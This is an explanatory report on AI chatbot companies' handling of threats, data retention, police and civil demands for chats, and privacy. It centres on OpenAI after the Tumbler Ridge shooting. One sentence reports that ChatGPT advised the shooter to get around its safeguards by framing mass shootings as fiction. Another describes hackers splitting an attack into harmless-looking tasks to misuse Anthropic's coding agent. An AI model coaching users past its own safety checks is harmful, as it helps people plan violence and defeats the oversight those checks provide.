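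Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, CP24 reported. Another 27 people were wounded. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, then killed herself.

OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found the second account only after her name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to law enforcement. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described these events in a 26 February letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon.

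Sam Altman wrote in a letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account. Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), a local news site, published the letter on 24 April.

By then, the parents of a critically wounded girl had sued OpenAI in British Columbia, alleging that the company had known the shooter was planning a mass attack (Fortune, 2026). Victims' families filed seven more lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 in September (The New York Times, 2026). The September complaints accuse executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026). The provincial government announced its own legal action in July. In the California cases, a judge ordered most of the shooter's chats released to the public in December.

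The plaintiffs allege negligence, so they must show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care. US courts usually hold that a person has no duty to control or warn about someone else's conduct. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient threatens. OpenAI is not a therapist, and no public evidence shows that the shooter named a victim to ChatGPT before the ban. But the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI was more than a bystander because its product took part in the conversations. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee (2026) writes that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

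### How OpenAI changed its threshold

OpenAI's published policy in 2025 was to refer a chat to police when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. OpenAI did not refer users who threatened to harm only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

Canadian ministers met company representatives two weeks after the shooting and left disappointed at the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The justice minister threatened legislation. In the letter sent two days later, O'Leary set out several changes:

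- OpenAI could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.
- Mental health and behavioural experts would help to assess difficult cases.
- Canadian police would get a direct contact at the company.
- OpenAI would improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review how sensitive its automated systems are.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. She also wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months earlier, but she did not say whether the new criteria took effect before the shooting. If they did, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have found Van Rootselaar's. Solomon later said OpenAI would re-examine old cases and report any that met the new standard, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

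OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives the current threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, which uses "structured criteria" to rate the risk. OpenAI has not published those criteria.

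OpenAI's published wording still includes "imminent", but the word's meaning seems to have changed. OpenAI now says it would report an account that it banned eight months before the attack, although it saw no imminent planning there at the time. Users cannot tell from the published wording how vague a threat can be and still be reported to the police.

Other large companies had broader published standards in 2025, but these covered their services in general, not chatbots specifically. Google said it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Microsoft's wording closely followed the SCA's emergency exception. Meta said it works with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety.

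### Should companies have to report threats?

Supporters of a legal duty to report users argue that the company can see the danger, that a report would prevent harm, and that false alarms are tolerable. CIPPIC adds that banks must report suspected money laundering and that health professionals must report some dangerous patients, whereas OpenAI set its own threshold.

OpenAI saw something alarming in the shooter's chats in June 2025, but chats show only part of a person's life. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that police knew about her mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only what she wrote. CIGI treats this gap as a reason against a duty to report. The same gap also supports such a duty, because a report would have let the police read the chats alongside what they already knew.

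Users can also easily hide their plans from the company. OpenAI missed Van Rootselaar's second account. CP24 cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. A killer who follows that advice is hard to tell from a novelist. If someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no company sees the chats, so none can report them.

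It is less clear whether a report would have prevented the killings. Police who already knew about the guns might have visited again or asked a judge for permission to seize them. They might also have decided that the chats added too little to justify acting. At most, the evidence shows that a report would have given them another chance to act, with eight months to do it. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor in Calgary, told 620 CKRM that a reporting rule should be considered but that nobody should treat it as an easy fix.

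The comparisons with banks and doctors support only a limited duty to report users. A doctor usually knows the patient. A bank can check a suspicious payment against years of transactions, and its report goes to a financial intelligence agency, so a false alarm rarely leads to police visiting the customer. Child abuse images are a poor comparison too, because possessing them is itself a crime and software can match copies of known ones. A sentence about wanting to shoot someone is harder to interpret, since it may be a plan, a song lyric or frustration after a bad day at work.

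### False alarms when real threats are rare

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if very few users are dangerous. Let *p* be the share of users who are real threats, *s* the share of those threats that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent users it flags by mistake. Then:

share of flagged users who are real threats = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Nobody outside the companies knows the true values, so the example below uses invented ones:

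- **Users:** 800 million people use the chatbot over a year.
- **Real threats:** One user in a million, or 800 people, is planning serious violence and reveals it in a chat.
- **Detection:** The automated system flags 90% of those people.
- **False alarms:** It also flags 0.1% of everyone else.

The system flags 720 dangerous people, but it also flags about 800,000 innocent ones. If the company reported every flag, the police would have to search through about 1,100 people for each real threat.

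Companies do not report every flagged user to the police. Suppose human reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users who are flagged and 10% of the dangerous ones. The company then applies a strict test of imminence, which clears 95% of the remaining innocent users but also half of the remaining dangerous ones, because they have not mentioned a date or target.

| Stage | Real threats left | Innocent users left | Share who are real threats |
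|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | 799,999,200 | 0.0001% |
| After automated detection | 720 | 800,000 | 0.09% |
| After human review | 648 | 8,000 | 7.5% |
| After a strict imminence test | 324 | 400 | 45% |

Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on whether reports go to the police before or after human review. If 20 million of the users were Canadian, police in Canada would receive about 216 reports a year after human review, 16 of them involving real threats. Police forces across the country could look into that many, but automated detection alone would send them about 20,000.

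The share of correct reports also depends heavily on how rare threats are. If one user in ten million is dangerous, about 65 real threats and 8,000 innocent people remain after human review, so fewer than 1% of the reports are correct.

### Human review, milder responses and imminence

People who favour reporting can answer that nobody proposes sending flags to the police without human review. In the example, that review removes most of the false alarms, but the assumption that it clears 99% of innocent users is optimistic. Reviewers mostly read the same words that set off the detector, and they will find it hardest to judge unlabelled dark fiction, or rage at a former partner that the writer will never act on.

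A legal duty could also make reviewers less willing to clear anyone. If the only penalty is for missing a killer, a company will also report harmless users, such as novelists. CIGI expects this to produce many ambiguous referrals, and each would take police time to put in context. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for "a clear and transparent threshold that protects the companies" (paNOW). Legal protection for reasonable decisions not to report would help most, because it would reduce the pressure to report everyone.

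Milder responses can make mistakes less harmful. OpenAI can point a user to a crisis line, or ban an account and let its owner appeal. It may notify a teenager's parents of possible acute distress without showing them the chats. Police can also check their records or phone someone before sending officers to the door. But a milder response is only useful if it reduces the danger. When OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, she learned that it had noticed her chats, but nobody who could visit her or remove the guns knew about them.

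Requiring a threat to be imminent protects innocent users best but misses the largest number of real threats. In the example, it cuts false reports from 8,000 to 400 but leaves unreported 324 dangerous people whom human reviewers had correctly identified. It also delays intervention until an attack is close, when police have the least time to act. A better test would require the threat to be credible and serious, and use imminence to decide how fast and how forcefully to respond. Under that test, a trained reviewer who believes someone is preparing to shoot people could tell the police even if the attack seems months away.

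### Canada's proposed law

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced in June, requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this requirement almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill does not impose a duty to report violent threats, and the requirement relies on a would-be attacker choosing to talk to the crisis service.

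Chatbot companies would also have to give a new regulator the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide when to notify police, along with the number of notifications, the agencies involved and the circumstances. They would publish this information, except for the circumstances of each notification and anything else that could prejudice an investigation. Because of the words "if any", a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria.

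Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, recommended something close to this in March. He argued that people should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them, and that Canada should not require companies to disclose more user conduct to the authorities. Publication would let outsiders compare companies' thresholds and see how often each one contacts the police. The dispute over false alarms depends on how many of the reports were right, which outsiders could learn only if police also published what they found.

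British Columbia's attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but objected that it did not require companies to report violent content. The federal minister responsible, Marc Miller, told her that the government preferred guidelines, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The federal government had reason to be cautious. When it consulted in 2021 on rules that would have made platforms monitor users and quickly report them to police, critics warned of over-reporting and surveillance of lawful speech, as Geist (2026) recalls in another article.

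A reporting requirement would also have to satisfy Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which forbids unreasonable searches. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. A duty to report what a human reviewer has already found would be easier to defend than a duty to scan everyone's chats. The same is probably true in the United States, where a company that searches because the law requires it may count as a government agent under the Fourth Amendment.

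As of 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Even without an amendment, Section 52 may be broad enough to allow a duty to report users to the police, because it would require chatbot companies to take any measures that future regulations set out for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone.

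## Retention periods and government requests at OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers

OpenAI could give police the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account because it still had the data. Companies mostly decide for themselves how long to keep chats, so another company might have had less data, or more. Google normally keeps a temporary Gemini chat for 72 hours. Anthropic can keep a Claude chat for two years if its safety systems flag it, even if the user has deleted it.

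### Consumer accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep a saved chat until the user deletes it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, instead sets a default limit of 18 months.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen it |
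| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans | 72 hours |
| Chat used to improve models | No fixed limit once de-identified | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen it |
| Chat flagged for safety | No fixed limit | Up to 2 years | No fixed limit |

Microsoft also keeps conversations with Copilot, its consumer chatbot, for 18 months. Users can delete them sooner and can refuse to let Microsoft train models on them.

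The 18-month limits matter when a dispute arises long after the chat. If someone discussed a contract with a chatbot in January 2025 and the other party sued in December 2026, Gemini and Copilot would normally have deleted the chat by then, while ChatGPT and Claude would still have it unless the user had deleted it.

Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside human reviewers, but it keeps the reviewed copy even if the user deletes the original.

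Rating an answer can also extend how long a provider keeps a chat. When a Claude user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. If a Gemini user who has turned off chat history sends feedback, Google collects up to 24 hours of that user's chats along with the feedback and keeps any staff-reviewed data for up to three years.

### Anthropic's five-year period

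In 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train models on their chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* extended retention to five years for those who agreed and left it at 30 days for those who did not. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms, and after that they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude. The change applies to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes. It does not apply to Anthropic's business, government and education products, or to use of its API.

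Anthropic's 30-day period for an ordinary saved chat starts when the user deletes it, while the five-year period applies to a de-identified copy in the company's training systems. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but does not remove it from training runs already under way or models already trained. Anthropic does not clearly state whether deleting a chat also removes the de-identified copy within 30 days.

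Police with a warrant for a named person's chats would have trouble finding them among de-identified copies, but a copyright plaintiff could use those copies without the names. Allowing training therefore probably increases users' exposure to bulk discovery more than to warrants. It may also make it harder for them to claim that their chats were confidential, since the judge in *Heppner* counted Anthropic's training on chats against the defendant.

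If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company keeps the prompts and answers for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven, whether or not the user allows training. If a user writes and deletes a chat on 1 March 2026, Anthropic would normally erase it by the end of the month. If the chat is flagged, the text could last until March 2028 and the score until March 2033. Even without the text, the score could show an investigator that Anthropic's software had classed the user's chat as a violation.

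Safety enforcement is sometimes wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. These figures cover bans rather than flagged chats, so they do not show how many chats Anthropic keeps for two years. But its policy gives no shorter retention period for chats flagged by mistake.

OpenAI and Google are less specific. OpenAI's exception for security and legal reasons has no time limit, and Google may keep some data longer to prevent fraud and abuse. Users cannot tell from this wording whether the companies will keep a flagged chat for months or years.

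### Business and developer accounts

Organisations usually have more control over retention than individuals. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the organisation sets the retention period, while on the smaller Team plan, OpenAI lets each user decide. Developers get different terms, set out in pages such as Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Data logging and sharing* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

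| Product | How long the provider keeps chats | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | For the period the organisation sets | The period |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Zero data retention, if OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic's Claude Enterprise | Until someone deletes them | A fixed period of at least 30 days |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention, by agreement |
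| Gemini API | Up to 55 days in logs | 7, 14, 28 or 55 days |
| Google Cloud | Up to 30 days for suspicious prompts | Zero data retention, after several steps |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | For the period administrators set | The period |

Anthropic's descriptions of how long the Claude API keeps data do not quite match. The table uses its general policy for business customers, but its developer guide, *API and data retention*, says the company does not keep prompts and answers by default, except with its strongest models. A customer with sensitive data would be safer assuming 30 days of retention unless its contract promises less.

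Records of AI agents' work can be kept much longer. Anthropic sells the agent tools Claude Code and Cowork, which employees can run on their own machines. Employers can monitor sessions in these tools through a compliance service, and Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years by default. An employer can set a shorter period, but if it keeps the default, it could have to search six years of its agents' work in a lawsuit.

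### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Even under a zero data retention arrangement, Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years, and any data the law requires it to keep. The arrangement excludes features that need storage, such as uploaded files, and does not cover the ordinary Claude Team and Enterprise apps. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review.

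Providers have also disagreed about whether to offer zero data retention with their most capable models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for models it considers especially open to misuse, on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests or accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it would miss them. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had trouble adopting the models under this rule, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

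OpenAI took a different approach in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which customers keep their chats on systems they control. Automated checks look for patterns across related chats and report only the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI, so its staff do not see the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the company was still testing this with early customers.

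About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees do not need to review the chats.

Willing's headline overstates the change by calling it the end of the 30-day requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default in November, when the company added Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to the list. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention, but Anthropic describes this as temporary until the new system is ready.

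Customer-controlled storage protects a bank's chats from a demand to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the chats still exist. If a former employee sues, the bank may have to search and produce them. Under ordinary zero data retention, the provider would have no copy, and the bank might not have one either. Willing quotes Anthropic's claim that its system offers the same "complete privacy" as zero data retention, but the claim is accurate only about what Anthropic can see.

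The companies also need to explain more clearly who holds the data when customers use a model through another provider's cloud. Google Cloud requires customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, but Anthropic's developer guide says the data stays in Google's environment. A litigant who wants those chats may have to ask both companies.

### What police need to obtain a chat

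Outside emergencies, OpenAI requires a warrant for the text of chats, while xAI's looser wording could allow a subpoena instead. Anthropic's published policy could too, because it requires "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or warrant, without specifying which data each can be used to obtain. But Anthropic's report on government requests uses a search warrant as its example of a demand for content, so the company may apply a stricter rule than it publishes.

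If the Fourth Amendment protects chats, police would need a warrant whatever the company's policy. The policy's wording matters more if courts reject that protection or an agency uses an administrative subpoena. In those cases, OpenAI has publicly committed to refusing, but Anthropic and xAI have not ruled out complying.

Anthropic and OpenAI both generally tell users about government demands, but Anthropic adds an exception for cases in which a child is at risk. If a court order delays the notice, OpenAI promises to tell users later, for example when the order expires. Anthropic's short policy does not include that promise, so its users have less assurance of learning about a demand after a gag order ends.

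Anthropic gives business customers extra protection by generally asking government agencies to approach the customer first. A law firm that receives such a request can object that some of the chats contain privileged advice, which Anthropic could not easily know.

Anthropic takes requests from police by email, according to Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests*, while OpenAI uses an online portal.

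### Requests from other countries

Foreign agencies must address their requests to OpenAI's US or Irish company, depending on where the user lives. Google divides responsibility for Gemini in much the same way.

A foreign agency that wants data from OpenAI's US company may have three routes:

1. It can send its own country's legal order directly. OpenAI may comply if the order would bind a company in that country and if disclosure is consistent with US law and international human rights norms.
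2. It can use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which it asks the US government for help and a US court issues the order. Courts without a suitable treaty can send a formal request called a letter rogatory.
3. If its country has an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 statute, it can send certain orders straight to the company.

The first route probably works better for account details than for the text of chats, which the Stored Communications Act would generally protect if it covers ChatGPT. A British detective could use the UK's agreement in a serious case, but a Brazilian detective would usually have to go through the treaty process to get the same chat.

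Irish police need an order authorised by a judge to request data from OpenAI's Irish company. Agencies in other countries normally have to go through their own government and the Irish legal system, though OpenAI may sometimes accept a foreign order directly if Irish and EU law allow it.

US police may still be able to obtain European users' chats under OpenAI's arrangement. The CLOUD Act requires providers covered by the SCA to produce data they possess or control, wherever they store it. Suppose an American prosecutor serves a warrant on OpenAI's US company for a French user's chats. OpenAI's policy is to direct the prosecutor to Ireland, but a US judge could still order disclosure if the US company can retrieve the chats. OpenAI would then have to reconcile that order with the GDPR's limits on foreign judgments. The outcome depends on who within the company controls the data, and OpenAI's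 published policy does not explain this.

Anthropic publishes no separate rule for foreign requests. It applies the same standard of valid legal process to them and asks the requesting agency to name its country.

### How many requests the companies receive

OpenAI received 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, more than 21 times as many as in the first half of 2024. The figures in the table below come from OpenAI's reports and leave out the first half of 2025.

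| Period | Account data | Text of chats | Emergencies | Total | Requests in which OpenAI disclosed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 | 24 (65%) |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 | 54 (76%) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 | 209 (68%) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 | – |

Government requests to OpenAI rose more than fourfold from the second half of 2024 to the second half of 2025, then by a factor of 2.6 in the next six months. Over the full two years, they more than doubled every six months on average. Part of the growth came from ChatGPT gaining users. Investigators have probably also learned that chats can be useful and that OpenAI will answer a proper request.

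The share of requests that led OpenAI to disclose data shows no clear trend over time and varies more by type of request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of requests for the text of chats and 65% of requests for account data, but only one of ten emergency requests. The rate for chats may be higher because a judge has usually approved such a request before OpenAI receives it. The figures do not distinguish refusals from cases where OpenAI found no matching account, so a low rate does not prove that the company resisted.

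These requests still involve few people. OpenAI disclosed data from 392 accounts in that half-year, including chat text from 84. About 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so that is roughly one account in two million.

Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half it received:

- 2 requests for content, covering 8 accounts, and it provided data in both cases
- 20 requests for account data, covering 55 accounts, and it provided data in 7 cases
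- 7 requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts

Anthropic disclosed data in 9 of 22 cases, or 41%, compared with OpenAI's 68%. Anthropic could be stricter, but the difference could also reflect its practice of referring agencies to its business customers. With only 22 cases, a few faulty requests would change the rate considerably. As of 23 July 2026, the latest report on Anthropic's transparency page covered the second half of 2025, so the public cannot yet see whether requests to Anthropic have grown as fast as those to OpenAI.

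Comparing the two companies' figures requires care because Anthropic counts every account that a request covers, while OpenAI counts only accounts whose data it disclosed. OpenAI also leaves preservation requests out of its totals, although it honours them.

OpenAI reports between 0 and 249 US national security demands for the second half of 2025. The top of that range would equal 81% of all its other government requests for the period. Anthropic uses narrower ranges but publishes them after a one-year delay, and it reports 0 to 99 for 2024.

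Older technology companies receive far more requests. According to Voronoi, governments sent Meta 374,516 in the first half of 2025, including about 46,000 emergency requests, and Meta supplied data in nearly 79% of cases. That total covers the whole company and doesn't show how many requests concerned its chatbot, Meta AI. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could receive many more requests if police come to treat chats like social media messages.

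### What the counts leave out

Companies send far more material to the authorities through child safety reports than in response to government requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made about 160 such reports for every government request it received. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period, most of them after software matched an image to a known one. Counting only government requests therefore greatly underestimates how often data leaves these companies.

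The reports also leave out civil lawsuits. OpenAI handles civil subpoenas separately, and its government figures don't include them or the order to produce 20 million conversations, even though that order exposed more people's chats than all the government requests in the table.

Anthropic has also faced civil discovery in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where a federal judge in California ordered it to produce a sample of 5 million records of prompts and Claude's answers. Concord and other music publishers had sued the company in 2023, alleging that it had copied their song lyrics to train Claude. With such a sample, the publishers could search Claude's answers for lyrics, much as the newspapers searched ChatGPT's for articles.

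OpenAI pointed out in its own case that Anthropic had volunteered a sample. A single prompt and answer also usually reveals less than a complete conversation. Still, governments asked Anthropic for content from only eight accounts in the second half of 2025, while one lawsuit involved millions of exchanges.

New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, apparently as part of an inquiry by several states. The states' requests included documents on user engagement and on effects on minors and older people, according to PR Times' *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

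These subpoenas concern the companies' conduct, so the companies may not count them as requests for user data. But an internal file on how ChatGPT responded to a distressed teenager could include what the teenager wrote. The published figures would then not show how many users' chats reached regulators this way.

### Legal duties and company choices

Some of these rules apply to every provider that comes within the relevant law, while others are commitments a company has made for itself.

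| Subject | What the law requires | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chats | Preserve relevant evidence for a lawsuit | How long to keep chats otherwise |
| Deleting chats | Respect erasure rights in the EU and some US states, with exceptions | Whether to offer deletion more widely or erase chats sooner |
| Police demands | Obey a valid warrant or challenge it in court | Whether to insist on a warrant when the law might accept less |
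| Notice to users | Obey an order that forbids it | Whether to tell users when no order forbids it |
| Civil discovery | Produce relevant, proportional evidence that no law protects | Whether to object, negotiate a sample or appeal |
| Child sexual abuse material | Report apparent offences it learns of, if the statute covers the provider | Whether to search for the material |
| Publishing figures | Use ranges for US national security demands | Whether to publish other US request figures |

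The EU's Digital Services Act requires covered online services to publish information about orders from national authorities. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* meets this requirement for its Irish company. OpenAI's US reports on government requests are largely voluntary. Anthropic publishes similar European reports for the parts of Claude that the Act covers.

OpenAI has said that it keeps some flagged images despite zero data retention because federal law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. That law covers only the SCA's two kinds of provider, so users arguing that the SCA protects their chats could cite the statement as evidence that OpenAI considers itself such a provider. The statement would not bind a court, and a company might be a provider for uploaded images without meeting the SCA's conditions for every chat.

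Voluntary commitments can have legal force once a company publishes them. A contract may let a business customer sue over broken retention terms, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false privacy promise as a deceptive practice. But companies usually reserve the right to change their terms. OpenAI, for example, can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers if it notifies them in writing first. Under one alternative to zero data retention, OpenAI stores their chats in encrypted logs on its own systems and bars human review "unless required by applicable law".

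## How much to keep, with the case for retention and the case for deletion

If a company promises that nobody will read its logs "unless required by applicable law", a court can still order it to hand them over. Keeping no logs makes the promise unnecessary. European law encourages companies to hold less data through data minimisation, which means collecting only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. The GDPR also bars organisations from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires.

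But chatbot companies also have reasons to keep more data. According to Abdalla, participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion saw real trade-offs between minimising data and keeping it to improve accuracy, personalisation and safety.

### What stored conversations are good for

Some misuse can be detected only by looking across many chats. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. They had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Investigators who could see only the latest message would have had little chance of mapping the operation.

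Stored chats can also be evidence of a crime. In the Grok harassment case, the FBI obtained from xAI's records the prompts used to make about 200 pornographic videos.

People who sue a chatbot company may need its records even more. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account eight months before the attack. If it had erased that account's chats a month after the ban, the victims' families would have had much less evidence of what the company had seen. Sometimes the user's own chat history is enough. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, found his conversations saved in the ChatGPT app on his phone and quoted them in their lawsuit against OpenAI.

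No public case appears to show a chat log clearing a suspect, but an older case suggests how one might. In 2009, New York prosecutors dropped a robbery charge against Rodney Bradford, a teenager who had updated his Facebook page from his father's home in another part of the city at about the time of the robbery. His alibi depended on when and where someone had typed the update, and hardly at all on what it said. A chatbot company could preserve evidence for the same kind of alibi by keeping login times and network addresses without the text of the chats.

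Memory features let a chatbot use earlier conversations. A participant interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) had talked to a chatbot about a father's death, and valued that it could connect new feelings to what the participant had already told it. A short note that the user can edit might be enough for this, without a full transcript, but an outsider could search a list of someone's griefs and illnesses more easily than a year of chats.

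The last major use of stored chats is training. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. One aim is to make the chatbot less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame that tendency for suicides, so this work may make ChatGPT safer as well as more useful.

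### Leaks and human readers

Anything a company stores can leak. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. In December 2024, a chatbot provider called WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025, researchers found ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some with passport numbers and medical records. A shorter retention period would have limited the first leak but done less about the second, because users had created public links to those conversations without realising who could find them.

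Showing chats to contractors is a different kind of exposure, because OpenAI chose to do it. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that contractors do not see usernames, but a summary of the user's saved memories can appear above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI runs the chats through a privacy filter first, but its documentation warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers, and the company acknowledges that sensitive details get through.

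Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but says it does so only for users who have turned the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users this, the company pointed to a help page, but only after the story was published.

In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were. They say "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court appears to have ruled on the claim as of early December. OpenAI does not deny that contractors read chats, so the case may depend on what it told users and whether they agreed to the reviews.

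In Europe, the missing usernames may not help OpenAI much. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone.

Faster deletion would not stop contractors from reading chats, because they can read a chat on the day someone writes it. Users need a clear choice about human review as well as a limit on storage.

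### Whether people hold back

Lawyers and researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or research because they fear the consequences. If someone decides not to ask about a symptom because chats are stored, the harm occurs even if nobody ever demands the logs.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026 found that only 25% knew that courts or police could demand AI chats. Of those who used AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone they trusted, such as a close friend, parent or doctor. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and offers its own chatbot service, so it benefits from alarming results, and it did not weight the answers. Still, the low awareness fits the independent research.

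Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. About 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average respondents doubted that their chats would stay private. Even so, 47% discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% discussed their finances and 13% sought legal guidance.

The researchers also gave each person 30 short scenarios in which someone received their chats. People found the sharing more acceptable if they had consented or if the company had removed identifying details. The type of recipient, whether a hospital, a technology company or a government agency, made no detectable difference. Respondents may object to any sharing they did not agree to, or the scenarios may have been too abstract to bring out a specific fear of the police.

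Abortion seems to be an exception. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people about asking chatbots for sexual and reproductive health information. Participants came from states that ban abortion and states that allow it. Most accepted the privacy risks because the answers were useful, but they were much more worried about asking about abortion, where they feared prosecution and other harms. A sample of 18 cannot show how common this is. The interviews suggest that any chilling effect would be concentrated in topics where people fear the law, and a survey of overall chatbot use could easily miss it.

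*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested whether people are more open with a chatbot that says it will forget what they tell it. In the experiment, 127 Americans talked to a chatbot in two short sessions. For half of them it posed as a stranger that would remember nothing, and for the rest as a companion that would remember everything. When the first session was about loneliness and relationships, people were more comfortable with the stranger, by 5.96 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. Across all sessions, however, people were not significantly more comfortable with the stranger, and they did not write significantly more to it or report being more honest.

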